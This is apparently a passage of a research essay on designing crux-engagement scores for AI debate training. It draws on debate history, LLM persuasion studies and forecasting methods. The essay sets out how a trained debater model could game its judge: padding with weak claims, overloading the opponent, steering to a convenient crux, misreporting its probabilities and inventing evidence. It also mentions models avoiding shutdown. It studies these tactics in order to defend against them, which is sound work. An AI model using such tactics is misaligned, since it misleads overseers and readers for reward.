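Suppose a reader is undecided about the crux, so the odds are even. A strong argument that multiplies the odds by 4 brings the reader to 80% confidence. Ten independent weak arguments that each multiply the odds by 1.2 together multiply them by about 6.2, which brings the reader to 86%. A debater with ten such arguments should give all of them.

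If all ten come from the same survey, however, the reader should count them roughly once, and the odds rise only to 1.2, or 55%. Ten points are also worth little if each is too minor to change an informed reader's estimate. The No debater's remark about warm cars is probably one of these minor points, since drivers already know how warm their cars are and the traffic counts reflect their choices.

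A practical test is to delete a claim and ask whether a careful reader's confidence in the crux would change. If it wouldn't, the claim only adds length and makes the traffic counts harder to find. LMCA's dead-weight rating would miss much of this padding because it exempts bad arguments.

### Sum, mean and maximum

A scorer that grades each claim separately has to combine the grades. The table compares three ways of doing so, using grades from 0 to 1.

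| What the debater writes | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong claim (0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The strong claim and nine weak ones (0.1 each) | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| The strong claim and a second sound one (0.6) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Ten weak claims, one of which the judge wrongly grades 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The sum more than doubles when the debater adds nine weak claims, and the padded answer ranks above the one with two sound claims. Rubrics that mostly reward answers for what they include have a similar effect.

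Padding lowers the mean sharply, but the second sound claim, worth 0.6, also lowers it, from 0.8 to 0.7. A debater trained on the mean would learn to give only its best point. If it also made a weaker claim, it could raise the mean by splitting its best point in two. For example, claims worth 0.8 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.45, which rises to 0.57 if the debater splits the stronger claim and the judge grades both halves at 0.8.

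Weak claims don't raise the maximum as long as the judge grades them correctly. But if the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly crediting each weak claim, a debater who makes ten of them has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of at least one false credit, and with twenty the chance is 88%. Taking the maximum of ten claims amounts to best-of-10 selection within a single answer, so it favours whichever claim the judge overrates most.

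The 65% figure holds only if the judge's mistakes are independent. If a confident tone fools the judge about all ten claims or none, the chance stays at 10%. Ten claims on different subjects give the judge more separate opportunities to go wrong than ten versions of the same claim, so a debater trained on the maximum would probably learn to vary its weak claims.

### Claims that nobody answers

Claim retention measures the number or share of a debater's claims that survive the debate, so it relies on the opponent to rebut weak claims. It works if the opponent has room to answer every claim. Otherwise, a debater can improve its retention by making more claims than the opponent can answer.

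Suppose the Yes debater has room to refute four claims. If the No debater makes four, none survive. If it makes ten, six survive (60% retention), and if it makes twenty, sixteen survive (80%). Scoring by either the number or the share of surviving claims therefore rewards the No debater for making more claims than the Yes debater can refute.

Weighting the claims by quality doesn't solve the problem. If the Yes debater refutes the strong claim worth 0.8 and three of the nine weak ones, the remaining six are still worth 0.6 in total. The No debater would have scored zero with only its strong claim, but it now gets credit for the arguments that the Yes debater sensibly considered least worth answering.

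Replies also tend to take more words than claims. "Buses are packed at rush hour" takes six words, but a useful reply has to cover how full they are, on which routes, and whether the city could run more buses. Word limits like those in Kenton and colleagues' debate training apply to both sides, but 100 words can hold a dozen bare assertions or perhaps two proper answers.

### Fast talking in American debate

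Competitive debate in American schools and colleges has had this problem for decades. In policy debate, where two teams argue over a proposed government policy, judges and debaters keep a "flow", shorthand notes that track each argument and the replies to it. A gap in the notes shows that a team has "dropped" an argument. According to McCordick (2017), who debated for four years in high school, a dropped argument counted as conceded and therefore true, however silly it was.

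This convention makes judging easier, because seeing that nobody answered an argument takes less effort than deciding how good it was. It also led to "spreading", a blend of "speed" and "reading", in which debaters deliver more arguments than their opponents can answer, often at over 300 words a minute. McCordick recalls claims that prison overcrowding would destroy the ozone layer. A debater gains by including such a claim if the opponent may run out of time to refute it.

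Complaints about fast delivery are much older. The 3NR's *Debaters Have Been Criticized For Speaking Too Fast For Over 100 Years* (2020), a post on a debate blog, cites a journal article from 1918. Since the 1970s, dissatisfied coaches and sponsors have repeatedly started new formats:

| Format | Began | Intended improvement | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross Examination Debate Association (CEDA), colleges | 1971 | Slower debate with less jargon than the existing National Debate Tournament | Came to resemble the tournament it had left |
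| Lincoln-Douglas, high schools | 1979–80 | Debates about values, with more weight on persuasion | Faster speech and more evidence |
| International Public Debate Association (IPDA), colleges | 1997 | Untrained judges, no printed evidence, a new topic every round | Fast speech and jargon at some tournaments |
| Public Forum, high schools | 2002–03 | Debates that any reasonably informed person could judge | Speeches of 300 words a minute or more |

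The dates for the two high school formats come from the National Speech & Debate Association. McCordick writes that Lincoln-Douglas debate began after an executive of Phillips Petroleum, a sponsor of the national league, watched a championship debate in 1979 and could not understand it. CNN founder Ted Turner later advocated Public Forum for similar reasons. In The Stuyvesant Spectator's *The Devolution of Debate*, a student who competes in Public Forum describes a round at 325 words a minute.

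The history of the college formats comes mainly from Perez's (2023) master's thesis, *International Public Debate at a Critical Pedagogical Juncture*. CEDA grew while the National Debate Tournament shrank, and by 1995 many of the tournament's teams had moved to CEDA. The two organizations now cooperate, and CEDA helps choose the annual policy topic for colleges. IPDA's founders then tried to prevent the same drift through their rules. Debaters have only 30 minutes to prepare, so they cannot build large files of evidence, and judges need no debate experience.

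Perez interviewed students, coaches and former debaters about how IPDA was doing, and their opinions ranged from pessimistic to optimistic. Most of these accounts come from people inside debate, many of them critics of the newer style, and they don't measure speaking speeds over time. They also suggest that the drift had more than one cause, since fast delivery still helped debaters win and teams that moved from older formats brought their habits with them.

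Defenders of spreading argue that it lets debaters go into more depth than a slow debate for untrained judges. That is reasonable when the extra sentences develop an important point, but a count of dropped arguments rewards them even when they don't. Some judges therefore ignore an argument given without a reason, even if the other side never answers it. In a comment on McCordick's essay, a man who had judged school debates for eight years pointed out that no rule makes judges give every argument equal weight. A crux-engagement score could likewise grade unanswered claims on their merits.

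### How volume affects persuasion and accuracy

Even without such a convention, people seem to find a larger number of claims more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

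Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. Some instructed the model to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values, and one instructed it to provide facts and evidence. GPT-4o counted the checkable claims, and a version with web search rated their accuracy. The counts and ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.87 for counts and 0.84 for accuracy).

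The prompt that asked for facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the facts prompt raised the number of claims from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

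Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training method:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

These averages imply that inaccurate claims rise from about one to about seven per conversation, and accurate claims from about five to about sixteen. Participants may therefore learn more while also being misled more often.

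The experiments included a form of best-of-N selection. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, they sampled 12 or 20 replies and used the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The effects were smaller with commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less.

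Nobody told the selecting model to favour longer lists of claims. So a crux-engagement score could encourage claim inflation even without counting claims, if its judge responds to volume as these participants did. The increase was small, about one claim, but reinforcement learning could raise the number further than selection did.

The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product of making more claims, since one model that the researchers told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Checking facts would therefore improve accuracy, but a debater could still be rewarded for filling its answer with true but trivial claims.

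*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters who had practised against the AI and studied how it argued. The AI wrote about 294 words per message and was 4.1 points more persuasive than the debaters. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage disappeared.

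Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

The time and length limits changed other things besides the number of claims, so they don't prove that claims alone made the difference. Coaching led the human debaters to make 54% more claims, but their gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might persuade people: each claim could add a little, a longer list could be more likely to contain the argument that suits a particular person, or people could treat a long list as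 a sign of a strong case. Inflating the number of claims is a way to exploit the last of these, but the data don't show which reason is right. The conversations also had no opponent, who might have exposed the weak claims or failed to keep up with them.

### A score that penalized long lists

A score can count irrelevant claims against a debater. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) show how well this works on a task with reference answers. They took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on moral theories. For some questions, they gave a model the premises and had it recover the conclusion, and for others they did the reverse. A model judge then matched its answers to the reference list.

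The score, called F1, combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's answers that match the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the model found. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference list has one conclusion and the model gives only that one, F1 is 1. If the model gives the right conclusion and five others, recall is still 1 but precision is 1/6, so F1 falls to 0.29. Models often gave three to six conclusions when the list had one. This was one reason the twelve models in the first experiment averaged only 0.39 to 0.51.

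The score's penalty, meant for long lists, also affected some good answers. One reference claim, for example, was that deception and breaking promises are wrong. Models often split such a claim into two correct statements, one for each half. The judge compared each statement with the whole claim, found that neither matched, and gave the answer an F1 of zero.

In follow-up tests with newer models, telling each model how many premises to give helped more than any other change. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.49 to 0.67. Asking for only the most likely conclusion was riskier. GPT-5.1's score improved to 0.67, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell to 0.20, because a model limited to one answer scores zero when that answer is wrong.

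The benchmark is small, and the judge agreed only moderately with a human rater. Kierans and colleagues also knew how many premises each reference argument had. A contested question has no reference list, so nobody knows the right number of points, and the judge has to decide which claims are relevant.

### Limiting and merging claims

The simplest response is a claim budget, a fixed number of points that each debater may make about the crux. An evaluator can't know the right number in advance, but can choose one small enough that the opponent has room to answer every claim. If the Yes debater can refute four claims, a budget of four removes the advantage of overloading it. A smaller budget also gives the judge fewer chances to make a mistake. With three weak claims instead of ten, the chance that the judge wrongly credits at least one falls from 65% to 27%.

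Debaters can get around a limit on claims by packing several points into one claim. "Drivers value privacy, need room for shopping and hate crowded buses" gives three separate reasons in one sentence. Counting every assertion would stop this but would also penalize explanation. The No debater's good argument contains several assertions that belong together, including that traffic didn't change and that most new riders had previously walked or cycled.

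A better rule is to count two reasons separately if one would still count after the opponent refuted the other. The preference for privacy would still count if buses turned out to have plenty of room, so privacy and crowding are two points. Three statistics from the same survey count as one point, because they would all be weakened if the survey proved unreliable. This rule handles both compound points and duplicates, and it is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which ten facts from one survey counted roughly once.

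Merging claims before grading them also avoids the error in Kierans and colleagues' score. If a rubric asks for a reason and evidence, and the debater gives them in different sentences, the judge should read the two together. But a model that merges claims will make mistakes, and debaters could exploit them. A debater could cite "three in ten drivers" in its first speech and "the ministry's own research" in its second without saying that both refer to the same survey. The opponent would benefit from pointing this out, so the evaluator could let the opponent propose merges for the judge to check.

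The evaluator could also ask each side to nominate its best point and require the other to answer it. Each debater would have to choose before seeing the judge's grades, so it could no longer make ten weak claims and benefit from whichever one the judge happened to overrate. With only one claim, the chance of a false credit in the example returns to 10%. The opponent would also have to answer the strongest part of the case instead of attacking only the weakest.

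Training could still erode this advantage, because over many debates a debater could learn which kinds of claims the judge tends to overrate and nominate those. Nomination also disadvantages a debater whose case depends on many small, independent pieces of evidence. Ten weak arguments together brought the reader to 86%, but one of them alone would bring the reader to only 55%. An evaluator could let a debater nominate such a group as a single point, provided that the debater explains why the pieces are independent and the opponent has enough room to challenge that explanation.

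## Naming a convenient crux

Limits on the number of claims reduce what a debater can gain by saying more about the crux, but they don't help if the debater can influence which point counts as the crux. In the free-bus debate, the Yes debater might open with "This debate is about what it costs to collect fares. Ticket machines, inspectors and card fees use up an eighth of the fare revenue, and free buses would save all of it." If the figure is correct, a scorer that accepts collection costs as the crux should give the passage high marks, because it makes one relevant and well-supported point. But few people would change their minds about free buses because collecting fares turned out to cost a little more or less than they had thought.

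A convenient crux is a point that a debater presents as the crux because it is easy to score on, even though the disagreement does not depend on it.

### How the wrong point becomes the crux

The simplest method is to name a convenient crux first, such as collection costs. A scorer that takes the crux from the opening speeches will then grade the rest of the debate on how well it addresses those costs. The No debater will get no credit for traffic counts, although they bear on the point that matters most.

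A debater can also move the crux when the debate is going badly. After reading the traffic counts, the Yes debater might write, "Traffic was never the heart of the matter. What counts is whether passengers board faster." A scorer that extracts the crux from the finished transcript may accept the new crux if the two sides go on to dispute boarding times at length. Some moves are useful, however. In the original exchange, the debaters began with whether drivers would switch and moved on to how often the buses run, which helped a reader judge the first question.

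The opponent may have no reason to object to a convenient crux. Suppose each debater has good data on collection costs and would score 0.8 for discussing them, but only 0.5 for discussing drivers, where the evidence is thin. If an evaluator scores the debaters separately, each scores 0.3 higher by treating collection costs as the crux. They don't need to agree on this beforehand, because once one debater raises collection costs, the other scores higher by responding than by changing the subject. They may also disagree sharply about the costs, which makes the exchange look like an honest dispute.

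Scoring each debater by its lead over the other removes the shared gain, because in this example both leads are zero whichever point they discuss. But each debater would then push for the point where its own lead is largest.

### How far a point would change someone's mind

A test with probabilities can expose a convenient crux. Suppose the Yes debater thinks it 80% likely that free fares would draw people out of cars. It gives free buses an 85% chance of being the right policy if that claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, so its overall probability is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.74. The No debater accepts both conditional probabilities but thinks the claim only 20% likely, so its overall probability is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.41. For now, this example assumes that both debaters report these numbers honestly.

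Learning the truth about drivers would move the Yes debater up by 0.11 or down by 0.44. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out, as they must for anyone whose probabilities are consistent. Squaring them first prevents this and gives an expected squared change of 0.8 × 0.11² + 0.2 × 0.44² = 0.0484. The same calculation for collection costs gives a very different result:

| The Yes debater's view | Free fares would draw people out of cars | Collecting fares is expensive |
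|---|---|---|
| Probability that the statement is true | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability for free buses if it is true | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Probability for free buses if it is false | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Overall probability for free buses | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Expected squared change | 0.0484 | 0.0001 |

By this measure, the real crux matters 484 times as much as the convenient one.

The test can also separate a useful move from an evasive one. Suppose the Yes debater is 80% confident that the buses run often enough to attract drivers. It puts the chance that drivers switch at 90% if the buses run often enough and 40% if they don't. Its probability for free buses would then be 0.795 or 0.52, assuming that frequency matters only through its effect on drivers. The expected squared change is 0.0121, which is a quarter of the figure for the original crux but 121 times the figure for collection costs.

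### Value of information and value of discrimination

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts accurate and useful, measures cruxes in a similar way. Its value of information, or VOI, is the amount by which someone expects to improve a forecast of the main question by learning the answer to a smaller one. If U is the main statement and c is the proposed crux,

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U)).

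Here P(U|c) is the probability of U if c is true, and KL is the same divergence that measures how far training has shifted a model's outputs. For two probabilities p and q,

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The logarithms make changes near 0 and 1 count for more. This suits the institute's work on rare disasters, where it thinks a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

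Raw VOI is hard to interpret, so *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) divides it by the VOI of learning the answer to the main question. The result is the share of a person's uncertainty about the main question that answering the smaller one should remove. For the Yes debater, that share is about 20% for whether drivers would switch and less than 0.05% for collection costs.

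A debater could also exploit this scale by proposing a crux that restates the main question. The main question itself scores 100%, so "whether the benefits of free buses outweigh the costs" would score close to 100% without helping the reader answer it. An evaluator therefore also has to require that people can investigate the crux without first settling the main question, which is why Sabien prefers cruxes that are more concrete than the original dispute.

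VOI describes one person. The institute's second measure, value of discrimination or VOD, describes how far a question should reduce the disagreement between two people:

VOD = D − [p × D(c) + (1 − p) × D(not c)].

D is their current disagreement about U, measured as the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. D(c) and D(not c) are their disagreements after learning that c is true or false. The weight p is a compromise between their probabilities for c, which the institute finds by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The Yes debater's odds on drivers switching are 4 to 1 and the No debater's are 1 to 4, so the compromise is even odds and p is 0.5.

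Once they know whether drivers would switch, the two debaters agree at either 0.85 or 0.30. D(c) and D(not c) are both zero, so learning the answer removes their whole disagreement. Now suppose the No debater would move to 0.42 or 0.40 on learning about collection costs, and also thinks the two answers are equally likely. The expected disagreement then changes by less than 0.1%. A negative VOD means the debaters should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

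### Finding informative questions

*Conditional Trees* tested whether searching deliberately for cruxes yields better ones than following public interest. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are forecasters with excellent records. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then suggested events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that probability. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view of extinction.

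The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten that had attracted the most users on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best interview question, about AI causing mass deaths and governments responding badly, would remove 6.34% of the forecasters' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

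The ninefold figure is imprecise because it comes from eight people making difficult forecasts, some of them very quickly. The popular questions were also a weak comparison, since nobody had chosen them for what they reveal about extinction. Still, the result is a reason not to identify the crux by how much people discuss a point.

The study also had other people rate the cruxes that interviewees named, although the researchers offered interviewees $1,000 if their interview produced one of the most valuable questions. Nobody was optimizing for the percentage measure, because the institute developed it only after collecting the data. The study therefore doesn't show how well that measure would work once debaters had trained to score well on it.

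### A long search for a shared crux

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find cruxes between people who disagreed strongly. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. They also proposed cruxes that events would settle, mostly by 2030. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

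The skeptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some participants attributed their changes to outside events. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the answer should remove about 5% of the disagreement on average. The skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 percentage points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic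 hardly at all. A negative finding, which both considered more likely, would narrow it to about 19 points.

Other questions mattered to one side only. The concerned group would become much less worried if leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, halved their estimates of the risk. Most skeptics who answered this question would not change their minds at all, because they didn't share those researchers' way of thinking. For the typical pair, learning the answer should increase disagreement by about 10%.

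The question about very rapid economic growth was the most informative one for the concerned group, at about 9% of the maximum, but it too should widen the gap. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four saw no effect.

A score based only on each side's VOI could therefore reward debaters for discussing a point that leaves their disagreement unchanged. Measuring VOD reveals this problem but can miss useful points. If the No debater's case depends on the budget and the Yes debater has already accepted the city's accounts, a mistake in those accounts might change only the No debater's mind. That could narrow or widen the gap between them, depending on the direction of the mistake, but the point deserves attention either way. An evaluator should look at both measures.

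### Training the probabilities

All these calculations assume that people report their probabilities honestly. A debater trained on a score that uses these probabilities would learn to report whatever numbers raise the score. The Yes debater could claim to be 80% sure that collecting fares is expensive, and report a probability of 0.90 for free buses if it is and 0.10 if it isn't. The expected squared change would be 0.8 × 0.16² + 0.2 × 0.64² = 0.1024, more than twice the figure for the real crux.

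A debater can also make a real crux look unimportant by claiming to be certain about it. If the Yes debater says it is 99% sure that drivers would switch, its expected squared change falls from 0.0484 to 0.003. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a calculation that counters this by combining one side's conditional probabilities with the other side's probability for the crux. Using the No debater's probability of 20%, the Yes debater's expected squared change rises to 0.24.

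The same adjustment mattered in their study. The question about METR ranked eighth for the skeptics with their own probabilities but second with the concerned group's, which also made its median VOI about 120 times as high. The adjustment still depends on honest conditional probabilities, and it would not correct the false figures for collection costs.

An evaluator could respond by checking the numbers for consistency. The law of total probability requires

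P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c).

If the Yes debater gave 0.5, 0.90 and 0.10 for collection costs, its overall probability would have to be 0.50, not the 0.74 it stated earlier. Rosenberg and colleagues used a version of this check. They asked participants for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), calculated the remaining probability, and asked them to revise their answers if it was impossible. Only six of 647 sets of answers were still incoherent afterwards, and the researchers dropped seven more because the calculated probability was an implausible 0% or 100%.

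This check is weak when the main probability is near the middle, as it often is for contested questions. Someone who gives the free buses claim a probability of 0.74 and picks P(c) and P(U|c) at random would pass about 57% of the time. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, as the typical skeptic did, and picks the same way would pass less than 1% of the time.

Asking many related questions makes it harder to pass by luck. ACCoRD, one of the benchmarks that Cooper and colleagues combined into their Conceptual Reasoning Index, tests models on nearly 14,000 consistency requirements of 18 types. For example, a model shouldn't consider "A and B" more likely than A alone, even when separate copies of it answer the two questions. Models generated the requirements, an automated process checked them, and the researchers then approved 567 by hand for use in the index. In August 2026 the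 best models still fell well short of perfect consistency.

A debater that fails a check on its crux may be reasoning inconsistently rather than trying to raise its score, so a failed check is weak evidence of dishonesty. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026) tested language models against the law of total probability and found widespread failures. The models' estimates for a whole population often disagreed with the combined estimates for its parts, and the combined estimates were more accurate.

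Passing the check proves even less, because many different sets of numbers are consistent. The false figures for collection costs satisfy the law exactly, since 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74. Checks may also catch fewer false reports as models improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, by Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, found that larger models responded to new evidence more consistently with probability theory. It calculated the models' beliefs from how likely they were to produce particular words, not from probabilities they stated. If stated probabilities improve in the same way, a debater will also be better able to give a consistent false account.

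The evaluator could make false reports harder by asking a fresh copy of the debater about ten possible cruxes without revealing which one the debater had named, so that the copy couldn't inflate that one alone. But if training consistently rewarded debaters for treating administrative costs as decisive, the copy might have learned to do the same. Probabilities from people or models outside the training are safer, but they describe what would change those judges' minds, which may differ from what the debaters' own arguments depend on.

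### When no single point is the crux

A more basic objection is that reasonable people seldom have a double crux to find. On difficult subjects, people usually weigh many considerations, so losing one changes their confidence without reversing their view. And a consideration that matters greatly to one person may matter little to the other. If one in five considerations is a crux for each person, independently of the other, only one in 25 is a crux for both.

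Rosenberg and colleagues' study of AI risk gives this objection some support. Even each participant's own most informative question would remove only about 5% of the uncertainty for the median concerned participant and 10% for the median skeptic. The question about METR was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. For the other 72 pairs, the best shared crux was one of 21 other questions. But these figures probably understate how often shared cruxes exist, because events before 2030 can reveal only so much about the rest of the century.

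The Forecasting Research Institute also suggests, as a general reason, that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two people would already disagree less. This is plausible when both have similar information about the question, but it isn't mathematically necessary. In the free-bus example, a single question settles the whole disagreement because the debaters disagree as strongly about drivers as about the policy.

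Defenders of double crux can also point to assumptions that many arguments depend on. If the two debaters learned that national law forbids the city to change its fares, their arguments about traffic, cost and crowding would all become irrelevant. People rarely mention such assumptions because both sides take them for granted. Such cruxes are probably more common in practical disputes between people with similar goals than in disputes about tax or religion.

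A crux-engagement score should therefore accept several partial cruxes and weight them by importance. Suppose 12% of a reader's uncertainty comes from whether drivers would switch and 8% from whether the city can afford free buses. A good answer about drivers should then score one and a half times as much as an equally good answer about the budget. Discussing collection costs, however well, would add almost nothing to the score. The weights can differ for each side, so a debater could get credit for answering what the opponent's case depends on even when its own case depends on something else.

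Weights are harder to assign when points overlap. Cleaner air might account for 10% of the reader's uncertainty on its own, but only 1% once the reader knows whether drivers would switch, since most of the improvement would come from fewer car trips. An evaluator should count only what each point adds to the others. Otherwise a debater could split one crux into several points and get credit for it more than once.

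Estimating those additions takes more work. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how participants would respond to several answers together, so they couldn't say how much a group of cruxes would explain. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about combinations of four events. Four yes-or-no points have 16 possible combinations and ten have 1,024, so an evaluator can cover every combination only for a short list.

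### Who should fix the crux

The debaters know their own arguments best, but they also gain most from naming a convenient crux. Requiring both to agree on the crux doesn't help if the same easy point suits both. It is better to have them name it before they know which side they will argue. They then can't choose a point that favours their side, although they can still choose one that is easy to discuss from either side.

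A judge who chooses the crux after the debate can include points nobody foresaw. But the judge has read only what the debaters chose to write, and may mistake the point they discussed most for the one that matters most. In both Forecasting Research Institute studies, popular topics were weak cruxes. Another risk arises if the same judge also grades the answers, because a debater that persuades the judge to accept collection costs as the crux gains on every passage about them. Using a separate judge for each task would reduce this risk.

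If an independent party chooses the crux before the debate, the debaters can't influence the choice. The main danger is that the party chooses the wrong point, as the model did when Reber and colleagues asked it to predict its own cruxes. It also matters who chooses. In *Conditional Trees*, the experts tended to value questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI, while superforecasters cared more about concrete harm. The samples were small, but a panel drawn from one group could easily overlook the other group's crux.

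The same applies to the choice of who settles the crux. One question in the AI risk study asked whether experts chosen by the concerned group would agree that someone had solved the alignment problem in principle. A yes would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2% but leave the median skeptic's unchanged. In the free-bus debate, a verdict from the bus company's own economists might also move only one side.

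Whoever chooses the crux can also influence the debate through its wording. McCaslin and colleagues adjusted the thresholds in their questions so that the answers wouldn't be nearly certain in advance. A No debater that could write the crux might ask whether free fares would persuade half of all drivers to switch. Almost nobody expects that, so the No debater would win the point easily without changing anyone's view of the policy. A threshold of 5% of rush-hour car trips would make the question much more informative.

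The most promising arrangement combines these approaches. Before the debate, an independent panel with members from both sides would set a short list of weighted points. After the debate, raters who don't know which debater raised a new point could add it if it would change their view enough. This would keep debaters from naming or moving the crux unchecked, but still allow useful shifts like the one to how often the buses run.

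*Conditional Trees* needed more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers for a single topic. That much work is feasible for a few test debates but not for the thousands that training requires. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could take over some of it. But debaters could then learn which points those models tend to accept as cruxes, so the evaluator would still need people to check a sample of the choices.

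## Score designs that resist gaming

Choosing the crux in advance keeps a debater from steering towards an easy topic, but the evaluator still has to grade what each debater writes about that crux. Researchers have tried several ways of making grades harder to exploit, mainly on other tasks such as peer reviews, summaries and medical advice. Judging how well their designs would work for crux engagement therefore requires some inference.

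### Multiplying four ratings

A simple design combines four of the ratings from LMCA, the dataset of expert-rated critiques:

score = centrality × strength × correctness × (1 − dead weight)

The formula is a constructed example with no published test. Its main attraction is that high ratings on some factors can't mask a very low rating on another.

| Reply about free buses | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Dead weight | Score |
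|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply with traffic counts | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Empty restatement | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest reply with padding | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Invented withdrawal of a survey, judge fooled | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Invented withdrawal of a survey, judge not fooled | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An average of the same four factors would give the empty restatement 0.73 and the honest reply 0.90, so a debater could earn most of the credit without giving a reason.

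The formula fails when the judge believes a spurious rebuttal. A debater can invent evidence as damaging as they like, while an honest debater is limited to real evidence, so a lie that the judge believes scores higher than the honest reply. With these numbers, lying scores higher on average than honesty if the judge believes more than 78% of the lies.

The correctness factor gives less protection than it seems to, because LMCA defines it as the proportion of the critique that is true. A critique with one invented survey and nine true remarks about buses still gets 0.9 for correctness, so the judge also has to lower the strength rating to penalize the invention.

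Smaller mistakes by the judge also matter. If the judge gives the empty restatement a strength of 0.3, the restatement scores 0.27, more than the padded but honest reply. The formula guards against a debater picking a convenient crux only if the judge rates centrality to the main question rather than to whatever point the debater has named.

### Removing and swapping passages

An evaluator can change the transcript and measure how readers' estimates differ, instead of asking a judge how strong a passage is. In a removal test, one group of readers sees the whole debate and a similar group sees it without one passage. Both groups then estimate, for example, the probability that free fares would draw people out of cars. If the average estimate is 60% without the No debater's traffic counts and 45% with them, the passage lowers the average estimate by 15 percentage points.

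An empty restatement should barely change a reader's confidence, but the Yes debater's concession about the outer routes should lower confidence that drivers there would switch. An evaluator who counts changes in both directions would therefore credit the concession, even though it scores zero on the product formula.

Later replies may repeat a passage's content, so the evaluator has to remove them along with the passage. If two passages cite the same survey, removing either one changes little because the other remains, so both look worthless. A debater could also exploit the test by splitting one argument into five steps that depend on each other. Removing any step would destroy the argument, so each would get credit for the full 15 points. The evaluator can avoid both errors by removing related passages together and crediting the group once.

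A swap test checks whether a rebuttal has anything to do with the claim it attacks. The evaluator attaches the rebuttal to a different claim, adjusts the wording to fit, and scores it again. The opposite claim is often the most revealing choice. Suppose a judge gives 0.6 to the complaint that the Yes debater "has not proved that even one driver would switch". The complaint fits the opposite claim equally well, so it scores 0.6 again and the difference is zero. The traffic counts might score 0.7 against the original claim and 0.1 against its opposite, a difference of 0.6.

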